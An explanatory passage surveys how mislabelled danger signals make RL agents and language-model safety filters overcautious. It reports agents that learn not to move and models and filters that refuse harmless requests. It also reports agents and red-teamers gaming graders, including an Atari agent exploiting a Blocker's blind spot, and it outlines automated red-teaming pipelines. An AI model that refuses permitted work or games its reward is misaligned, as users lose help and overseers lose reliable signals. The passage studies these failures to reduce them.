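In Circle, where labels covered whole episodes, the agent with the learned cost broke the rule less than a third as often and earned about a quarter less reward. Overestimating the cost should have this effect, and the team's plots show that the learned cost was slightly too high in Circle and close to the true cost in Goal. If the paper's margins are standard errors, the gap in violations is more than four standard errors, but the gap in reward is a little under two. In Goal, both gaps are well within the noise.

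The Circle result comes close to the experiment that research on language models lacks, because only the danger signal changed while the robot, task and training method stayed the same. But each condition had only three runs. The learned cost could also differ from the true cost in ways other than false alarms, and nobody trained a third group of robots on the learned cost with only the false alarms removed.

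### Raising the limit

If the learned cost is too high by a known amount, raising the limit by the same amount can correct for it. Suppose the limit is 5 and a policy's visits to wrongly flagged states add 3 to its estimated cost. A limit of 8 on the estimate then keeps the true cost at or below 5. Chirra and colleagues could not know the excess in advance, so they added a constant δ to the limit and tried several values in Car Circle. Adding δ improved performance, and larger values helped more.

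The safety guarantee holds only if δ is no larger than the excess. With a δ of 4 in the example, the true cost could reach 6. The excess also varies between policies, because it depends on how often each policy visits the flagged states. An agent that has learned to avoid them has no excess, so it can use all of δ on real danger. A value of δ that was safe when the developer chose it can therefore become unsafe as training continues.

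*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) instead assigns blame more precisely, using the product that RLSF abandoned. Its model reads a run step by step and estimates the chance that no violation has happened yet, multiplying the estimate by a factor between 0 and 1 at each step. If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 at one step, that step has a factor of 0.11 and is assigned most of the blame. To prevent the numerical collapse, the software adds the logarithms of the factors and limits how low each logarithm can go.

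In the earlier example, the loss for the safe state becomes

−20 log p − 30 log(1 − pq),

where q is the estimated chance that the rest of the segment is safe. Once the model has learned to recognise the real danger in the 30 unsafe segments, q is close to zero there and the second term hardly depends on p. The 20 safe segments then push p up to 1, and the false alarm disappears. The method cannot clear a safe state that occurs only alongside danger, since nothing in the labels tells the two apart. Across 12 simulated tasks, Low and colleagues found that agents trained this way met their safety limits reliably and remained competitive with methods that know the true cost.

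*SafeMIL* (2025) uses a cruder remedy, averaging. It learns a cost function from pieces of bad runs, but some of those pieces contain only good behaviour. It therefore scores large groups of pieces together, because a group drawn from bad runs should still have a higher average cost than one drawn from mixed data.

### Labels that reach back before a fall

A walking robot may stumble many steps before it falls, so a useful warning has to come early. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a safety critic, a model that predicts danger, for a simulated four-legged robot. They labelled a state unsafe if the robot fell within the next H steps. This is correct for some states, because the fall was already unavoidable, but it also produces false alarms for states from which the robot could easily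 have recovered. A larger H produces more of these false alarms.

A shield changed the robot's action whenever the critic's predicted safety fell too far. The team varied H, the number of steps the critic looked ahead, and tested the robot under stronger pushes than in training. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance of success and reward. At 50 steps, the shield intervened more, the robot earned less reward, and performance tended to get worse as the pushes grew stronger. This fits the idea that false alarms cause overcaution, but predicting further ahead is also harder to learn, so the critic may have been less accurate overall, missing more real dangers as well as raising more false alarms.

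The loss function already allowed for some mislabelling by multiplying the weight of an unsafe label by a constant factor for each step between the state and the fall. With a factor of 0.95, a label ten steps before the fall has 60% of full weight, and one fifty steps before has 8%.

*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) tested an even cruder labelling rule. The researchers took each safe state in a dataset, simulated one step of random actions from it, and marked every resulting state unsafe, which gave nearby states contradictory labels. In two environments, Swimmer and Hopper, adding a safety filter trained on these labels to an existing agent still lowered its safety cost at a similar level of reward. The researchers saw weaker results elsewhere and suggest that such labels generalise poorly. Still, the many false alarms did not reliably make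 the agent overcautious, perhaps because most of them concerned random actions that a trained agent would seldom choose.

### Exaggerating danger on purpose

Many researchers overestimate danger deliberately, because an agent that learns by trial and error can break something before it learns better. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of catastrophic failure. To the usual prediction error they added the term

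α × (average estimated danger of recorded actions − average estimated danger of the current policy's actions).

Minimising this term raises the estimated danger of actions the agent's current policy favours, relative to actions it has taken before. The constant α sets how much the estimate is exaggerated. Before acting, the agent draws an action and checks that its estimated danger is below a threshold. If it is not, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold tightens after a batch of runs with many failures.

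A larger overestimate of the danger lowers the paper's bound on the failure rate. According to the paper, however, a stricter safety limit slows learning of the task. In experiments on simulated robots, stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower gains in reward. Even so, the method cut failures by up to half compared with earlier methods, and the agents ended with comparable or better reward. Failures continued even with the limit set to zero, mostly early in training while the critic was still inaccurate.

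These agents may have avoided lasting overcaution because the exaggeration fades. When the agent's behaviour matches its records, the two averages are equal and the extra term no longer raises the estimates. An inherited segment label has no mechanism that makes it fade. The experiments varied the safety limit but not α, so they don't show how much the exaggeration itself reduced reward.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also starts from a pessimistic estimate and tightens it as data accumulate. Other methods base the pessimism on disagreement among several critics. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) adds a multiple of the critics' standard deviation to their mean. If the mean is 4, the standard deviation 1 and the multiple 2, the estimated cost is 6, so the agent must reject the action under a limit of 5 even though the mean is within it. The paper acknowledges that this narrows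 the set of permitted policies. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the most pessimistic of four critics, and its agent behaved more conservatively in the environment where prediction errors were largest. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions as well as unsafe ones. With all of these methods, an agent may avoid something only because it has little data about it.

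*SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) describes the most extreme starting point, which is to treat every state as unsafe until the agent learns otherwise. The method multiplies each reward by the estimated probability of staying safe. If that estimate starts near zero everywhere, the agent gains almost nothing from any action and has to discover by chance which actions are safe.

A developer can also set the rate of false alarms directly. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, gave a language model a description of the danger and told it to write a cost function stricter than that description. The function must flag every known unsafe example, and the share of safe examples it flags must fall within a range the developer chooses. If the function fails either test, the language model tries again. The method predicts danger by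 simulating what happens next, and the simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run. With a wider danger zone, a robot sliding towards a wall enters the zone after fewer simulated steps, while the simulation is still more accurate.

Safe reinforcement learning methods are often pessimistic because underestimating cost may be both more common and more harmful than overestimating it. An agent that looks for actions with a low estimated cost will tend to find those whose cost the critic has underestimated, which is the optimizer's curse with the sign reversed. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) counters this by adding an extra cost near places where the agent met danger before, and reduces it when the critic starts to overestimate. It also argues that overestimates spread less through the critic's later updates,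 because the agent tends to avoid those actions. But avoiding them also deprives the critic of the experience that would correct the overestimates. *Safety Modulation* (2025) instead penalizes large estimates to stop its critic from exaggerating future risk.

### Timid agents with accurate signals

Agents can become just as timid when every danger signal is correct. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trained a simulated robot hand to handle a pen under progressively lower cost limits. Failures fell, but the policy became more conservative each time, and at a limit of 0.01 the agent learned not to move. The paper attributes this to a lasting bias from heavy penalties for real failures early in training. Resetting a different agent partway through training to try to remove such a bias led to many more failures.

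Low cost can also hide this kind of behaviour. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rival methods often kept their costs down by staying in safe but unproductive regions and never finishing the task, so they would have ranked well in a table that reported only danger.

### A blocker trained by people

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games for about four and a half hours and block any action about to cause a catastrophe. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to take over. When the Blocker stops an action, it substitutes a safe one and penalizes the agent.

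The team wanted the Blocker never to miss a catastrophe, so they accepted false alarms. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents had no catastrophes and still played well. They also earned more reward than agents that were penalized but not blocked, so any remaining false alarms did no visible harm to learning.

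Road Runner was harder because agents discovered that dying at the right moment let them repeat the first level for more points, and one found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to recognise an approaching death. The team spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This is strong evidence that correcting labels can reduce deaths, but it isn't evidence about overcaution, because the paper doesn't break the wrong labels down into missed dangers and false alarms. False alarms are easy to overlook because they only lead an agent to do something less often, whereas reward gives it a reason to find and exploit missed dangers.

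Collecting labelled catastrophes also takes longer as agents improve. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to label each frame and saw one catastrophe in every 166 frames, so collecting 120 catastrophes took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one frame in 100,000 showed an attempt to cause one. Collecting 120 at that rate would take about 110 days.

### Repairing an agent with an unreliable critic

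Software can also repair a trained agent. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a loop that searches for starting positions from which the agent gets into danger, changes the agent, and searches again. The search reports only failures that really happen, not spurious counterexamples. But simulating a full run after every small change is slow, so a safety critic estimates whether the change has worked.

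Because the critic can be wrong, the loop repairs it too. It requires the critic to predict danger for every stored starting position that still leads to danger. This corrects missed failures, but the loop doesn't require the critic to predict safety for positions that have become safe. Suppose an agent used to hit an obstacle and now stops three metres short, but the critic still predicts a collision for any stopping distance under five metres. If other positions still need repair, the next round will push the agent to stop five metres short. The loop already checks which stored positions remain dangerous, so it could use the results to correct the critic's false alarms as well as its missed failures.

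Boetius and Leue expected their approach to produce less conservative agents than methods that train on an abstract model, because it avoids the errors of abstraction. They had not yet tested it.

### Environments that no agent could solve

Some software searches for environments in which an agent does badly, much as a red-teamer searches for prompts. If the search simply minimises the agent's reward, it can build an environment where success is impossible, as it is for a driver when a pedestrian appears one metre in front of the moving car. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe adversaries that walled off the goal of a maze. In another test, an adversary pushed on the joints of a hopping robot and, once allowed its full strength, drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

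Such an adversary can make passivity look optimal. If one maze has no route to the goal, every policy's worst-case score is zero, so a skilled agent does no better by this measure than one that never moves. If moving also carries a small energy penalty, the agent that never moves scores higher.

Dennis and colleagues replaced low reward with regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent earned. Their method, PAIRED, estimates the best achievable reward by training a second agent in the same environments.

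| Maze | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

With these illustrative numbers, an adversary that minimises reward picks the first maze and one that maximises regret picks the second. The paper also proves that if every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, minimising the worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists.

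The team then tested the agents on mazes they had not seen. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the reward-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. The study measured skill, not caution, so it shows that impossible tasks waste training but not that they teach an agent to stay still.

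Regret can also be wrong. If the second agent cannot solve a solvable maze, the regret is zero and the adversary has no reason to use that maze. PAIRED also compares the second agent's best attempt with the first agent's average. If two equally skilled agents each succeed half the time through luck, the best of several attempts will nearly always be a success, and the first agent's regret will appear to be about one half. This is a new kind of false alarm, because the apparent regret comes from bad luck rather than a lack of skill.

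### The same errors in language models

Inherited blame has a close parallel in language models. A judge usually gives one verdict on a whole answer, and in the simplest reward-based methods that verdict raises or lowers the probability of every word in it. If a harmless explanation of how a chemical works appears in 20 answers that pass and 30 that fail because they contain something dangerous elsewhere, the model may learn to avoid the explanation. Longer conversations should make this worse, just as longer segments do for robots. Judging each passage separately should reduce it.

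The guarantee does not carry over, because it depends on an evaluator who never misses a danger. If a judge flags only 40 of 100 answers that contain the same dangerous passage, the passage gets a p of 0.6 and counts as safe. Audits have found judges that miss far more than this, so a language model trained on inherited labels could be overcautious about harmless material while still being careless about harmful material.

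Results from experiments with deliberately pessimistic critics apply only partly to language models. A conservative critic overestimates the danger of unfamiliar actions, but its estimates fall as the agent gains experience. A fixed judge that wrongly flags harmless uses of the word "kill" will keep doing so at the same rate, however many examples the model trains on. A robot that stands still also usually loses its reward for the task, whereas a language model that refuses a request may lose nothing unless the developer rewards helpfulness separately.

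Regret could help filter red-teaming reports. A developer could give each flagged prompt to a second model and discard the prompt if the judge rejected all of that model's answers too. But the second model could satisfy the judge by refusing, and the prompt about killing a Python process would then stay in the training data as a failure that the first model should have avoided. To prevent this, the score would have to count refusing a harmless request as a failure, so someone would first have to decide which requests are harmless.

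## Developers' reports on overcautious systems

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters that guard its Claude models. One filter checks what the user sends. The other scores Claude's answer as it appears and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. To train the filters, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that lists harmful and harmless topics, and language models used it to write examples (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

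The chat model did not train on these examples, so any overcaution that the team caused or fixed was in the filters. A filter can only pass or block in response to a false alarm, whereas a chat model can hedge or change the subject.

### Attacks that did not answer the question

Some of the training data came from automated red-teaming. A language model outlined a long conversation designed to extract a forbidden answer, wrote it out stage by stage and tried it on a target system. Other language models judged whether the reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. Attacks that drew a harmful reply went into a pool of successes.

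Filters trained on every attack in the pool flagged too many harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues found that the supposedly successful attacks often had not obtained an answer to the harmful question behind them. For example, an attack meant to extract a recipe for a nerve agent might end with a general explanation of how pesticides work. If the judge counts that as a success, the filter trains on a conversation about pesticides labeled "harmful". Such mistakes could also have multiplied, because the red-teaming model used examples from the pool when it wrote new attacks.

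The team's remedy had five steps.

1. Put the original harmful question to a helpful-only model, which has had no training to avoid harm, and keep its reply as a reference answer.
2. Show Claude 3.5 Sonnet the question, the reference answer and the answer that the attack obtained.
3. Ask whether the attack's answer contains enough of the information in the reference answer.
4. Keep the attack for training only if it does.
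5. Add nearly as many harmless queries about the same dangerous subjects, such as "What is sarin gas?"

The attacks and the harmless queries together generally made up less than 2% of the training samples.

Unlike the first judges, the second judge can compare the flagged answer with a reference answer. In the audits, judges that saw only the flagged answer tended to repeat one another's mistakes. The second judge has less reason to rely on alarming words, since both answers may contain them. It could still discard a successful attack whose harmful content differs from the reference, but that mistake would make the filter miss attacks rather than block harmless prompts.

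Steps 4 and 5 deal with different causes of overcaution. Step 4 removes false alarms, and step 5 corrects the imbalance created by red-teaming that produced only harmful examples. Sharma and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for the two steps separately, and they caution that they did not test all their practical advice in controlled experiments. Their account is good evidence that false alarms can make a filter overcautious, but it doesn't show how much of the problem false alarms caused.

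Results from two of the team's systems suggest that other causes can matter more. The prototype that outsiders attacked in a bug-bounty programme refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The team attributes this to prioritising robustness in the design and thresholds. An improved version refused about 1.74%. The team trained both on automated red-teaming data, although it may have screened the data differently for each.

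A third version, limited to chemical weapons, left out the red-teaming data. Preliminary experiments had shown that the "benign" queries in that data, added to correct an imbalance, were too close to the harmful categories, which made the labels noisy.

Human red-teamers also produced doubtful successes. The bug-bounty programme offered up to $15,000 for an attack that could extract answers to ten dangerous questions, and a language model graded the answers by looking for expected key phrases. Some of the best-scoring participants reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly innocent. Others drew out very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters. This is a case of the optimizer's curse in which people did the searching, and a developer who trained on the highest-scoring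 reports would have included many answers of little use to an attacker.

### A written list of harmless topics

The constitution for the chemical-weapons filters lists three groups of topics to allow: harmless chemistry, such as cosmetics and the colours of fireworks; everyday subjects, such as making a sandwich; and harmful subjects outside the filters' remit, such as fake IDs. Several entries use the vocabulary of weapons production, including "Purification of natural gas" and "Developing release systems for a computer program". They serve the same purpose as look-alike prompts, because a filter cannot classify them correctly from words like "purification" and "release" alone.

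Adding harmless examples from this list improved the filters' robustness to attacks by over 40%, because of how the team set their thresholds. It chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as 5% on single-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. If a filter learns in training to give harmless prompts high scores, its threshold has to rise to stay within those limits, and the filter then misses more attacks.

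The filters trained without the list still had a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text, so general examples were not enough. Xue and colleagues found much the same with chat models. Leaving out any one of the three groups also made the filters worse. In preliminary experiments, the team treated unnecessary refusals as failures to train on. It found topics that one version blocked too often, added them to the list and retrained, which reduced false positives.

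The filters could also inherit caution from their starting model. Filters built on Claude 3.5 Haiku before its safety training did better than those built on the finished chat model. Sharma and colleagues suspect that a finished model may treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, even though the filters had to flag only chemical weapons.

Some of the caution was deliberate. The input filter's instructions require it to flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, so it would flag a hobbyist explaining an invented alphabet.

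The finished chemical-weapons system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and the increase was larger for chemistry.

| Test of the chemical-weapons filters | Wrongly or additionally blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Chemistry-related user queries | 3.4% |
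| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

GPQA is a test of advanced science, and Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate to the filters' limited ability in the subject. As evidence, they found that larger filters generally had lower false-positive rates on the chemistry tests at the same level of robustness. Such errors could persist even if every training label were correct.

The filters blocked 3.4% of 1,000 WildChat conversations, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused, which nearly doubled the total. Some of those blocks may have been right, because the instructions for selecting the conversations covered only whether the user wanted chemistry information, not whether the request was harmless.

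### A lower refusal rate, measured differently

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which evaluates Claude's answer together with the request that led to it. A linear probe, a detector that takes little compute and reads Claude's internal activations, checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic in December 2025, in a trial known as a shadow deployment. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. The system could tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each one led only to a check by the larger classifier.

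Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, an apparent improvement of more than sevenfold. The 0.38%, however, was a rise in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, for filters with a different constitution. The team also rebuilt the old design and estimated its refusal rate on production traffic, which gives a fairer comparison.

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 red-teaming queries |
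|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that sees request and answer | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

On this measure, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less often than the final one. The final design's main advantages were its robustness and its lower cost, about a thirtieth of the old design's. The refusal rates also partly reflect the team's decision to set thresholds for several of its classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat. The rates include every refusal, right or wrong, so they don't show how many of the blocked users had a harmless purpose.

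Training the probe ran into the same problem that made RLSF's robots avoid safe states, in which harmless steps are labelled harmful because of harm elsewhere in the same example. Each conversation has a single label, so if a harmful and a harmless conversation share the same innocent opening, ordinary training pushes the predicted chance of harm during that opening towards 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by weighting the loss at each position t by

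w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and z is the probe's score for harm, averaged over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the opening scores −3 and a harmful passage scores +3, each position in the passage counts about e⁶, or 400, times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then keep its low score for the opening at almost no cost. In a harmless conversation, a confident alarm attracts most of the weight, so training penalises it heavily. With the refusal rate held at 0.1% on WildChat, probes trained with both the averaging and the weighting let fewer attacks through than probes trained with either or neither.

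### Human labels, machine labels and a model that refused everything

Developers have also described overcaution in chat models themselves, but their main safety tests can hide it. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had people check answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts for safety violations. Refusals counted as safe, so the test could not penalise the over-refusal that Röttger and colleagues found in the same family of models. Meta also warned that its content standards probably favoured its own models.

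OpenAI has given a much fuller account of how labels affect refusals. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, compared human safety labels with rules that a language model applied. The rules concern simple yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer refuses, complies or criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

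reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The team fitted the weights w so that the reward ranked good answers above bad ones. A refusal of a harmless request ranks low. The table gives results for OpenAI's largest test model. Team members judged the answers in the first two columns, and the grader counted the XSTest refusals.

| Training | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
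|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| With human safety labels | 0% | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| With rules and a grader | 2.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The model trained on a machine's verdicts was much less cautious than the one trained on people's labels, though it also gave more unsafe answers. Machine verdicts are evidently not always more overcautious than human labels. When the team added the rules to a medium-sized model's reward based on human labels, over-refusal fell by about 16 percentage points.

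The row for human labels describes the team's second attempt. In the first, the model refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless requests in the training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The team then included a refusal among the poor answers to every harmless request, and the retrained model no longer refused them all.

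This could have happened without any wrong labels. It is the most extreme example of the one-sided-data explanation. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's comparisons, so Anthropic's red-teaming data, at under 2%, could still have been large enough to matter.

Another experiment by Mu and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of grader errors. They trained the same model with graders of four sizes, keeping the other settings fixed. On hand-labelled examples, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Over-refusal fell with larger graders, while safety stayed roughly constant. With the small graders, the model apparently learned mainly to refuse.

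This controlled result from a commercial developer shows that poor grading can cause over-refusal. It does not isolate the effect of false alarms, because the accuracy figures combine every kind of mistake. A weak grader might wrongly label a good answer harmful, but it might also miss a needless refusal and leave it unpenalized.

A model can be trained with some disputed refusal labels without becoming very cautious, at least when the training also penalises unnecessary refusals. The team's software marked 2,537 of the training prompts for a firm refusal, and people agreed about 90% of the time. That leaves roughly 250 disputed labels, although in some of those cases people may only have wanted a gentler refusal. The large model trained with the software's labels still refused only 3% of harmless requests.

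### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI then moved away from training models to choose between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that the company used for GPT-5. One scorer rates the safety s of an answer from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness h on the same scale, and the reward is

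r = h × s.

A refusal that explains itself and suggests a safe alternative can earn some helpfulness, but a bare refusal earns little.

With this formula, the scorer can raise more false alarms before training favors refusal. Suppose a full answer to a harmless request has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a constructive refusal has a score of 0.3. If the scorer wrongly gives the full answer a safety score of zero with probability f, the answer's average reward is 0.9 × (1 − f). Refusing earns a higher average reward only when f exceeds 67%, compared with 10% in the earlier example, where a penalty was subtracted.

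A vaguer answer is more likely than a refusal. If a partial answer has a helpfulness of 0.6 and always counts as safe, it scores higher than the full answer once the false-alarm rate f exceeds 33%, so false alarms might make a model withhold details without refusing. The tolerance also extends to real violations, because a model that is unsure whether an answer breaks the rules can earn more by giving it.

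The researchers tested the method by comparing two versions of a smaller model, one trained for safe completion and one trained to refuse. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same. Raters who did not know which version produced each answer compared answers to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time, the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time, and the two tied the rest of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's.

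Most of that gain may not come from reduced overcaution. A language model scored helpfulness on a four-point scale, and scores rose by more than a full point for malicious prompts but only slightly for benign ones. Malicious prompts usually call for some kind of refusal, and the new version refused more usefully. The scores also cover only answers judged safe, so the sets of answers being compared differ slightly.

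Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the change from o3 to GPT-5 with a question about setting off a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered a neutrally worded version but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same facts. GPT-5 withheld the technical values from the neutral version and pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, which a licensed display operator might still find overcautious.

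The new method came with a new policy on wrongdoing. The old policy required models to refuse requests that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so models may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. A "harmful" label that was correct under the old policy could therefore be a false alarm under the new one.

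### Overcaution in 2026

By 2026, the filters in front of a model could be far more cautious than the model itself. In its June system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged in the launch announcement that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

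In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, consulted experts, updated the training data and retrained the filter. In August, it reported that biology queries passed to the weaker model had fallen by about 85% in its tests.

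A filter that blocked a school biology question was working as Anthropic intended under the launch rules. Because the rules themselves were the problem, checking each training label against them would not have fixed it. The 85% figure measures how often the filter triggered, not how often it was wrong. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm), but it did not report what share of harmful requests got through.

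Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Fable 5.1's hacking filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

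OpenAI reports that, on difficult prompts from real use and human red-teaming, GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Like other comparisons of commercial models, this one can't show whether cleaner safety data contributed.

Developers also choose the prompts behind these results, and a low average refusal rate can hide a topic on which a system refuses often. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological sequences for danger, gives an outside measurement of how often three Claude models declined to assess a sequence.

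| Model | Benign sequences refused | Toxin sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many benign sequences as Opus 4.8. Its refusal rate for toxins was only slightly higher, and the margins of error for the two toxin rates overlap. Sonnet 5's extra caution therefore mostly affected harmless material. The figures don't show whether the cause was mistaken reports, one-sided data or a deliberate choice. Determining that would require Anthropic's training records.

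## Tests of ways to screen out false alarms

Screening means checking reported failures and removing or correcting the false ones before training on them. Anthropic screened the attacks it used to train its filters, but it also added harmless examples and did not measure the effects of these two steps separately. Other researchers have tested individual screening methods, but most measured label quality or the general quality of the model's answers, not over-refusal.

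### What a second check can achieve

Suppose a judge produces 1,000 reports, of which 160 are real failures and 840 are false alarms. A second check keeps 90% of the real failures and 10% of the false alarms. That leaves 144 real failures and 84 false alarms, so precision rises from 16% to 63%, but the check discards 16 real failures.

This assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, but audits have found that judges often misread the same answers. If the second check repeats the first judge's mistake on half of the 840 false alarms, those 420 remain, along with 10% of the other 420. That leaves 462 false alarms and a precision of only 24%. The table extends the example to more checks of the same quality.

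| Checks after the first judge | Real failures left | False alarms left (precision), unrelated errors | False alarms left (precision), half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 840 (16%) | 840 (16%) |
| One | 144 | 84 (63%) | 462 (24%) |
| Two | 130 | 8 (94%) | 424 (23%) |
| Three | 117 | 1 (99%) | 420 (22%) |

When the checks share errors, the second and third make precision slightly worse, because they discard more real failures while the same 420 false alarms pass every time. One check that makes different mistakes is more useful to a developer than several that make the same ones.

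### Comparing each label with its neighbours

Automatic label cleaning looks for examples that are labeled differently from similar ones. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied a four-step version of this method to 11 sets of safety labels from five public datasets, including BeaverTails and Anthropic's harmlessness data.

1. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
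2. The software finds each text's nearest neighbours and assumes that they have the same true label.
3. It estimates the share of wrong labels in each class from how often neighbouring labels agree.
4. It ranks the examples in each class by how well their neighbours' labels support their own, and flags the lowest-ranked ones up to the estimated share.

The method flagged between 2.2% and 15.1% of the labels in each set. In one flagged exchange from BeaverTails, a user asked how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the model replied that there was no legal way to do so. The exchange had been labelled unsafe.

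Zhu and colleagues may have introduced some of the errors themselves when they split Anthropic's red-teaming conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation. This probably explains why a request for "help coming up with a plan", followed by a polite question from the assistant, was labeled "harmful". When robots were trained with RLSF, each step was similarly given the label of the whole sequence.

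People then rechecked 2,000 online comments, half of which the method had flagged, and found wrong labels on 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the others. The paper therefore reports a detection rate of 69%, but this applies only to a sample that is half flagged. The method flagged 4.8% of the full set of comments, so at the same error rates it would have caught only about 10% of all the wrong labels.

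For overcaution, the direction of each correction also matters.

| Proposed correction | Number | People agreed | People disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toxic" to "non-toxic" | 97 | 73 | 24 |
| "Non-toxic" to "toxic" | 903 | 342 | 561 |

Accepting all 1,000 corrections would remove 73 false alarms and create 561 new ones. Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to find toxic comments that the original labels missed, and suggest having people verify the proposed "toxic" labels. A developer concerned about overcaution could accept only the corrections in the first row, which would remove the same 73 false alarms and lose 24 real failures.

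The team also trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, to classify toxic comments, using either the original or the cleaned labels. On the comments that people had rechecked, cleaning raised BERT's F1 score from 47% to 54% and GPT-2's from 41% to 55%. F1 combines precision and recall, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer false alarms. Nobody trained a chat model on the cleaned data.

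Comparing neighbours also works badly when errors cluster. If a judge wrongly flags 60% of harmless answers about stopping computer programs, most neighbours of any such answer will carry the label "harmful". The software will then accept the wrong labels and propose changing the right ones. A model that rereads each text could avoid this if it doesn't make the same mistake as the judge. *Protect* (2025), a paper on filters for business chatbots, took this approach after manual audits showed that many labels in its source datasets depended on keywords rather than context.

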